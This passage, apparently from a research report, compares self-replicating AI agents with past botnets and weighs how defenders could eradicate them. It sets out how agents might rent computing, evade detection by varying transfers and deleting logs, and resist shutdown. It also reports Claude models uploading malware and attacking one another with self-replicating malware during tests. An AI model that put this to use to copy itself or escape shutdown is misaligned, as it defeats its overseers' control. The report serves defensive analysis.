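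Defenders would then have to remove the copies themselves, the aim that botnet takedowns have achieved least often. Most GameOver Zeus infections, for example, were still in place six weeks after the operators lost control of them. Police removed Qakbot faster because they could send the malware's own commands to infected computers. They might not be able to do this with an agent that takes no orders from a server, in which case defenders would have to find each copy and clean or shut down its machine.

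The copies could also be hard to recognize. Palisade's agents used several tools to move about 119 gigabytes of model files, and set up each copy with different file locations and startup scripts. A few downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, although nobody had suggested it. Companies that use AI also transfer, download and set up models every day. Air and colleagues point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That comparison is a little unfair, because a huge file transfer and a busy GPU are easier to notice than most intrusions.

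Some ordinary malware also keeps running without orders. Conficker kept spreading after its author lost control, and Sality's program for redirecting cryptocurrency payments needed no new commands. Agents may not keep working well for long. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability over long periods as a major obstacle, because agents build on their own earlier output and small mistakes accumulate. The Toronto worm ran for a week without help, but no experiment has shown an agent population lasting for years as Conficker did.

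### Nobody to arrest

Arrests, rewards and public naming work only on people. Their value against AI agents would depend on whether a person released the agents or the agents began copying themselves on their own initiative.

If a person released the agents, police could arrest that person, as they did Mirai's creators. The copies would keep running, but the person might still control their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which the copies all share one cryptocurrency wallet with their developer, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, or each has its own wallet and pays the developer a share. With a shared wallet, the developer could withdraw the money the copies need to keep running, and so could police who obtained the keys. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since most people who build such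 agents will want a profit. Someone who releases agents as an experiment or to cause damage has no reason to keep a financial link to them.

If an agent began replicating on its own initiative, there would be no human operator to pursue. Prosecutors could not offer the agent a deal like the one that led Mirai's creators to work for the FBI, and police could not ruin its standing among criminals by publishing its name. Air and colleagues think such an agent would face extra barriers, because it would have to copy its own model out of its developer's systems or recreate it, and the most capable models may need specialized hardware. They expect better small models to lower the hardware barrier.

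Courts could still pursue the company that built or deployed the agent. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida judge who in 2025 refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. But a company can be responsible for copies it cannot stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes copies that keep acting in ways traceable to an organization after it believes it has shut them down. Copies also become harder to trace as their behavior changes. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them and seize their funds, but warn that developers might use this status to escape liability.

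The botnet record suggests that being unable to arrest an operator would matter less than it sounds. Defenders kept GameOver Zeus and the older versions of Conficker out of their operators' hands without arresting either operator. Conficker's missing operator even helped defenders, because the worm could not adapt without one. Defenders could not count on that advantage against agents that can change their own methods.

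### No command channel to take over

Seizing domain names, running sinkholes and sending false peer addresses all work against botnets because bots need to receive commands. Agents that already have their instructions may not need a command channel. Guan and colleagues argue that the Toronto worm had no single point of control whose removal would stop it. It ran an open-weight model, so no AI company could cut off its access to the model.

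Their experiment only partly supports this. The test network had five machines designated as having GPUs, and the other 28 depended on GPU machines for the model's responses. To run several experiments at once, the team supplied all those responses from a shared pool of GPUs, so in the main runs the worm never had to rely on GPUs it had captured. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, it installed the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. It could probably have built its own supply of GPU machines, but the tests did not show how well it would survive if defenders disconnected them.

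Agents that cooperated would need to communicate, which would give defenders something to attack. They would have to find one another and tell genuine partners from impostors. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that the descriptions agents publish about themselves are unverified. According to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and no current reputation system can keep out people who create many false identities. Both works are mainly about legitimate agents, but criminals' agents would have the same problem. Defenders could pose as partners, much as they posed as peers to break up GameOver Zeus.

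As in peer-to-peer botnets, a shared password would not stop defenders from impersonating members of the agents' network, but special hardware might. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and keys even from the machine's owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes agents that create their keys inside such an area so that nobody can extract the keys. This would make impersonation much harder. But the agents could run only on machines with suitable processors, and they would depend on the manufacturers to keep the protection secure.

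Agents could also work alone, as WannaCry's copies did when they spread widely without coordinating. Defenders would then have no network to infiltrate, but the agents would waste time attacking the same machines and could not share passwords or lessons from failed attacks.

### A different way into each machine

A patch can stop an ordinary worm from infecting new machines if the worm depends on one flaw. Guan and colleagues argue that a patch is not enough against a worm that generates a separate attack for each target, because it blocks only one of the worm's routes of infection.

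Suppose that ten weaknesses each independently affect 10 percent of machines, so about 65 percent of machines have at least one. If everyone fixes one weakness, a worm that relies only on that weakness has no targets left, but a worm that can use any of the ten can still enter about 61 percent of machines.

In experiments, Palisade's agents used a different weakness at each step of their chain. The Toronto worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines with newly published flaws. For two of those machines, it needed only one document with published attack instructions. Such a worm could start exploiting a new flaw before many organizations had patched it.

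Some older worms also had more than one way into a computer. Halstead and Righetti describe how NotPetya, which Russian hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter computers that already had the relevant patch. Conficker's second version had several ways to spread. Unlike these worms, agents would be able to find routes that their author had not planned.

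Halstead and Righetti's main finding is more encouraging for defenders. They conclude that the hardest part of making WannaCry and NotPetya was obtaining what they call an elite exploit, which works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. Both worms used EternalBlue, which reportedly took the U.S. National Security Agency almost a year to develop. About 400 million systems were vulnerable to it before Microsoft released its patch. In the data they use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both appeared within three months of EternalBlue's public release. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for such an exploit.

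If a worm needs an exploit that rare to cause a global outbreak, an agent that tries common weaknesses one machine at a time is less alarming. But Halstead and Righetti leave open whether a worm could do similar damage by combining many weaker exploits or by rewriting itself to evade defenses. The Toronto worm comes close to fitting both descriptions.

The Toronto experiment cannot settle the question, because its conditions strongly favored the worm. Every machine had at least one usable weakness and could be reached from every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, since each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time. The rest usually failed because the model had made mistakes in the attack code, though other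 copies could then try again. The evidence so far suggests that such a worm would be harder to stop with one patch than WannaCry but would spread much more slowly.

AI could also make elite exploits more common. Halstead and Righetti asked experts when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months. The experts' median answer was 2031, and a group of people with strong forecasting records gave 2029. The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed much greater skill at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

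### Renting computers instead of stealing them

An infected computer has an owner who may notice a problem, complain or accept help. An agent that rents a server and pays the bill creates no victim at the hosting company. It may still be defrauding people elsewhere, but they might not know where it runs. Defenders could not clean up by notifying the owners of infected machines. The American rule that lets one judge authorize searches across the country might not help either, because it covers damaged computers and a lawfully rented server isn't damaged.

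METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air and colleagues credit it with defining these agents as a distinct class of threat. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites METR's analysis in describing how such an agent might obtain computing power, copy its model to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut it down. The paper concludes that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult.

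Qu and colleagues describe four stages by which an agent could reach this point.

| Stage | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out tasks with accounts and computing that a person provides | Ending the program or canceling its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shutting down the machine or account it uses |
| 3 | Rent more machines and set up copies | Removing copies faster than the agent makes them |
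| 4 | Change its methods and code when they stop working | Removing copies faster than the agent makes them, while its tactics change |

The third stage follows the same rule of growth and removal as the earlier model of Mirai. If an agent pays for its own computing, its profit limits how fast it can replicate. Suppose a copy rents a GPU for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earns $48 a day. It saves $12 a day, so if it needs $360 to start another copy, it can do so every 30 days. The population would shrink if hosting companies closed accounts so quickly that the average copy lasted less than 30 days, and each copy lost its savings when it was shut down. A worm on stolen machines could grow much faster because it pays no rent.

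Whether agents can earn that much is uncertain. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Renting a GPU for Palisade's best small model costs $168 to $336 a week, so that income would cover only the cheapest rate. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, on which leading agents in 2025 completed only 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may do better. An agent that used a company's model to earn money could also lose access to that model. An agent with its own copy of a small open-weight model would avoid that risk but would probably earn less.

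Renting also gives defenders an advantage, because a hosting company can switch off a server without having to find a computer's owner and persuade them to act. The operators of Emotet and Qakbot rented the servers that controlled their hacked machines, and police took over many of those servers. Hosting companies can also check customers' identities. Allen and colleagues report that these checks were particularly difficult for agents in the RepliBench tests, though those tests date from 2025 and used weaker models than today's.

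Payments are another weak point. Most payment systems designed for agents use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar. Circle and Tether, two of the largest issuers, can freeze their coins and have done so to enforce sanctions. An agent could switch to a cryptocurrency without an issuer, but its savings might suddenly lose value. Qu and colleagues accept that companies and governments can make self-funding agents rarer, but doubt that such agents can be prevented entirely, because they can spread across providers and countries.

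### Agents that nobody has the authority to stop

Some developers want agents that nobody can shut down. Allen and colleagues call them "unstoppable autonomous agents" and ask who could stop one running on a decentralized network, where no single party can intervene. Reid and colleagues see a similar problem on the open internet. They recommend limits on spending and on the number of copies, but an organization can impose these limits only on its own agents. No mechanism exists to halt agents across many platforms at once, and a company that tried might not have legal protection for the disruption it caused.

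Parts of the technology already exist. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative paper, describes networks that sell computing to anyone, including computer programs, without requiring an account. It cites Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents reproduce and compete, as evidence that agents can already pay for their own computing with "no human able to reach in and stop them." Qu and colleagues are more skeptical, noting that most agents of this type, including those in Spore.fun, depend on one source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, which a change in a platform's rules can cut off. An agent can therefore run out of money even if nobody can shut it down directly.

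"Unstoppable" can also mean only that an agent's developers can no longer change its rules. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent whose rules are stored on a public blockchain. Its developers irreversibly gave up the right to change those rules on August 2, 2026, but anyone who holds the agent's secret key can still act as the agent, so a person may remain in control of it.

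People have stopped a program on a blockchain before, but with great difficulty. In 2016 an attacker began draining money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that stopping this required a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. Many independent participants had to adopt the change, and those who refused continued with a separate version of the blockchain.

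Agents spread across ordinary servers would lack even that common set of rules to change. *The Closing Window* cites a 2025 RAND report by Vermeer that considers extreme measures against an AI system out of human control, such as trying to shut down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground. Either measure would cause far more damage than any botnet in this history, so governments could justify it only against an agent population that threatened even greater damage.

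## Differences that would make AI agents easier to eradicate than botnets

Self-replicating agents would have weaknesses that ordinary malware doesn't. A bot is a small program that runs on almost any device, while an agent needs a large model, a machine powerful enough to run it and, in some cases, continued service from a company. Defenders could use these needs to find the copies or cut them off, though some of these weaknesses may not last.

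### Few machines can run the model

Palisade's largest Qwen model needed two H100 GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and the Toronto worm's model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs in four years, and that most of them had enough memory.

That is a small number compared with the roughly 400 million systems that were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft's patch. One server often holds eight GPUs, which would mean about 2 to 2.5 million suitable servers, and an agent could break into only some of them. The most capable models need even more hardware. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science in May 2026 that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present.

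This limit is weakening because small models keep improving. Palisade's two most successful small models have fewer than 40 billion parameters, which the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for a high-end gaming card. Air and colleagues therefore think consumer hardware could soon be enough. Anthropic's forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 rests on a similar trend. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters have gained about 13.7 points a year on a general index of AI capability. That index doesn't measure how often models succeed at replication, so the date is only a rough guide.

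Copies of a worm can share GPUs, so defenders could disable many copies by finding the few machines that run the model. In the main Toronto experiments, 30 GPUs served 15 networks at once, so an average of two GPUs per network was enough for a worm that reached about 20 machines.

Cheap household devices are a less convincing substitute so far. When Anthropic's researchers split a model across 15 television boxes, each box handled two of the model's layers, so the model needed all 15. If each box were switched on and connected 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available only 46 percent of the time. Unplugging one box would stop the group from working unless it had a spare. 华尔街见闻 claims that unplugging one box would make no difference, which may be true of a network of two million boxes.

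The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's test of the whole replication process, the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated Android devices were too small for it. Anyone who shut down that server would presumably have stopped the spread.

### Agents are easier to notice

Air and colleagues list four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs for running models, and scans of the network for other machines. They say defenders might miss these signs because the agents vary how they transfer the model and set up each copy, their activity resembles ordinary AI work, and they spread faster than people can investigate.

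Varying the tools and settings would fool a detector that looks for one particular program, but it would not make the model smaller. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than 13 hours from a home that can upload 20 megabits per second. An agent could send the files more slowly to attract less attention, but this would also slow its spread. At a tenth of a gigabit per second, the transfer would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

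A more serious problem is that large transfers are normal for some businesses. A sudden transfer of this size should stand out in a dentist's office, but perhaps not at a company that trains models. An agent would therefore be least conspicuous on the networks with the hardware most useful to it.

The Toronto worm left clear traces. Its copies contacted one another through unusual ports, added their own login keys to the machines they entered, and tried stolen passwords on one computer after another. But Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same model to delete logs or imitate normal traffic.

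Some devices would be good hiding places for part of a worm. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, finds that intruders increasingly stay hidden on routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where companies often have no monitoring software. This equipment has too little storage for a large model, but it might still run a harness that sends requests to a GPU elsewhere, as the smaller machines did in Toronto.

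### What suppliers could cut off

An agent may rely on several companies, each of which can refuse to serve it.

| Supplier | What it could cut off | What existing copies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | New downloads of the model | Keep running and copy the files to other machines themselves |
| Cloud company | Servers rented from that company | Run on hacked machines or at other companies |
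| Payment service | Money for rent and other costs | Run until the rent is due, or indefinitely on hacked machines |
| Developer of a closed model | All responses from the model | Nothing, unless they can switch to a model they control |

Model-hosting sites have the least power over copies that already exist. Blocking downloads would stop only the agents that fetch the model from a public site, as a few of Palisade's did, and people could still share the files. It would also inconvenience everyone else who uses the model.

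A similar problem arises with any public download. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that a Claude model uploaded malware to the internet during a security test, and that 15 systems downloaded and ran it before somebody took it down. Removing the file prevented further downloads but did not affect the copies already on those systems.

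The developer of a closed model has much more control, because every decision the agent makes requires a response from the developer's servers. If the company can recognize the agent's accounts, it can close them all at once, wherever the harness is running. No botnet in this history had a supplier with that much control. But the company could not stop an open-weight model the agent had already installed. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, which would have kept working if Anthropic had closed the account.

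Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs its own open-weight model. They chose not to let their worm use stolen accounts for commercial AI services, but they expect a future worm could. Stolen accounts would give the worm a more capable model and extra computing power, but only until the companies noticed and closed them. A cautious attacker could keep an open-weight model as a backup.

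### Identical copies share weaknesses

Every copy of an open-weight model starts with the same parameters, so a trick that works on one copy might work on all of them. Shared flaws have helped defenders before. One message could replace the whole peer list of any Kelihos bot, and PlugX accepted a self-delete command from anyone who controlled its server.

Defenders might also be able to stop agents with prompt injection, because agents act on text they read. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that a model follows them instead of its original orders. Defenders could put such instructions on a decoy computer and wait for agents to attack it. If the instructions made one agent shut itself down, they might do the same to others.

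Two papers show that one attack can work on many agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that spread between agents on a widely used platform and rewrote their main settings files, giving the attacker control of everything the agents could do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text that stays in an agent's memory files and influences the agent again when it reloads them. Its method could find openings in different agent systems without being redesigned for each. Both papers study attacks on ordinary agents, which regularly exchange messages and keep instructions in files. A hostile agent might be harder to reach or might ignore such text.

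Nobody appears to have published a test that used a shared weakness to eradicate a population of self-replicating agents. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes the closest experiment with identical agents. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to convert the same program into different programming languages, and the copies used self-replicating malware against one another. Identical models therefore don't necessarily cooperate, but the experiment did not look for a way to disable them all.

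Copies can also become less alike as they spread. They have different notes and settings, and the same model can respond differently to the same text. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls. An agent can install a different model from the one it uses, as Claude did with Qwen.

Even a very effective trick might have to work more than once. If it stopped 99 percent of the copies, the rest could rebuild the population, as in the Mirai example, in 20 days with a doubling time of three days or in less than seven hours with a doubling time of one hour. The survivors might also be the copies least susceptible to the trick.

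The harness could be an easier target than the model. Copies of the Toronto worm skip machines that another copy already controls. If defenders could imitate the sign the copies look for, they might protect uninfected machines, much as the broken versions of WannaCry protected computers from the working ransomware. The harness's details are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how easy this would be.

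### Defenders have AI too

The Toronto worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent. This gap could help defenders. A defender using the same model would only need to find the weakness, because the owner already controls the machine. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds weaknesses and helps fix them.

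Better security has already made large worm attacks much harder, according to Halstead and Righetti, who note that states carried out the recent major ones. AI could extend this improvement to organizations that can't afford many security specialists. It could find problems such as forgotten test servers and default passwords, many of which can be fixed without a software patch.

However, evidence from 2026 suggests that fixes are not keeping up with newly discovered flaws. Attackers exploited a serious flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and sharing Python code, within ten hours of its disclosure. Somebody published a working attack that used Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in Linux, before most versions of Linux had a patch.

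*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 the first attack on a software flaw came, on average, seven days before the patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for a long time could have skewed this average, and it excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits. Still, installing patches faster won't help much against attacks that begin before a patch exists.

Defenders don't need a patch to slow a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI worm may survive the loss of its original server, but that defenders can still block its spread by dividing networks, canceling stolen passwords and disconnecting infected machines. The Toronto experiment did not test these measures.

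### How quickly defenders would have to remove copies

In the earlier model of growth and removal, a population that would double every *D* days without removals grows at a rate of ln 2/*D*, and copies that last *L* days on average disappear at a rate of 1/*L*. The population shrinks when removal is faster than growth, so defenders need to keep *L* below *D*/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times.

| Case | Doubling time | Mean life of a copy must be below |
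|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Round figure for a fast worm | 1 hour | 87 minutes |
| Average over a week in the Toronto tests | 38 hours | 2.3 days |
| Television boxes, faster estimate | 3 days | 4.3 days |
| Television boxes, slower estimate | 6.25 days | 9 days |

The figure of 53 minutes comes from Live in the Future's report that Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours under ideal conditions. The simulation assumes that the agents always have another suitable target, so the figure is not a forecast. The estimates for television boxes use 虎嗅网's figure of 71 to 150 hours to set up one copy, and leave out the time to find and enter new devices.

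Companies detect intruders much too slowly to meet most of these targets. Kutscher reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. These figures cover only the time until someone noticed the intrusion, and cleaning up would add to that time.

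A median and a mean are not directly comparable, but if every copy faces the same risk of removal each day, the rule means that half of the copies must be removed within one doubling time. A median of 14 days is almost five times too long for a population that doubles every three days. Removal at that speed would only lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to 3.8, and it would make almost no difference to a population that doubles every hour.

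The comparison is probably too pessimistic for agents in company networks. Mandiant mostly investigates serious intrusions, often by people who are good at hiding, and few of these intruders need to move 119 gigabytes or keep a GPU busy. Organizations also discovered 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. Homes often have nobody to notice an infection, and some PlugX and Conficker infections lasted for years.

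Defenders have sometimes removed infections fast enough to stop a population that doubles every three days. When a European internet provider quarantined customers with Mirai, the median infection lasted 26 hours. Removing agents that quickly would be harder, because restarting a device removes Mirai but not a model saved in its storage. The provider also knew which customers to quarantine because Mirai's scans were easy to recognize.

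People could not routinely find and remove each new copy within 87 minutes. Against a worm that fast, defenders would need to disconnect suspicious machines automatically or slow the worm's growth by protecting potential targets. If they protected 90 percent of the targets and the agents wasted time on the protected machines, a doubling time of one hour would become ten hours. The population would then shrink as long as copies lasted no more than 14 hours on average.
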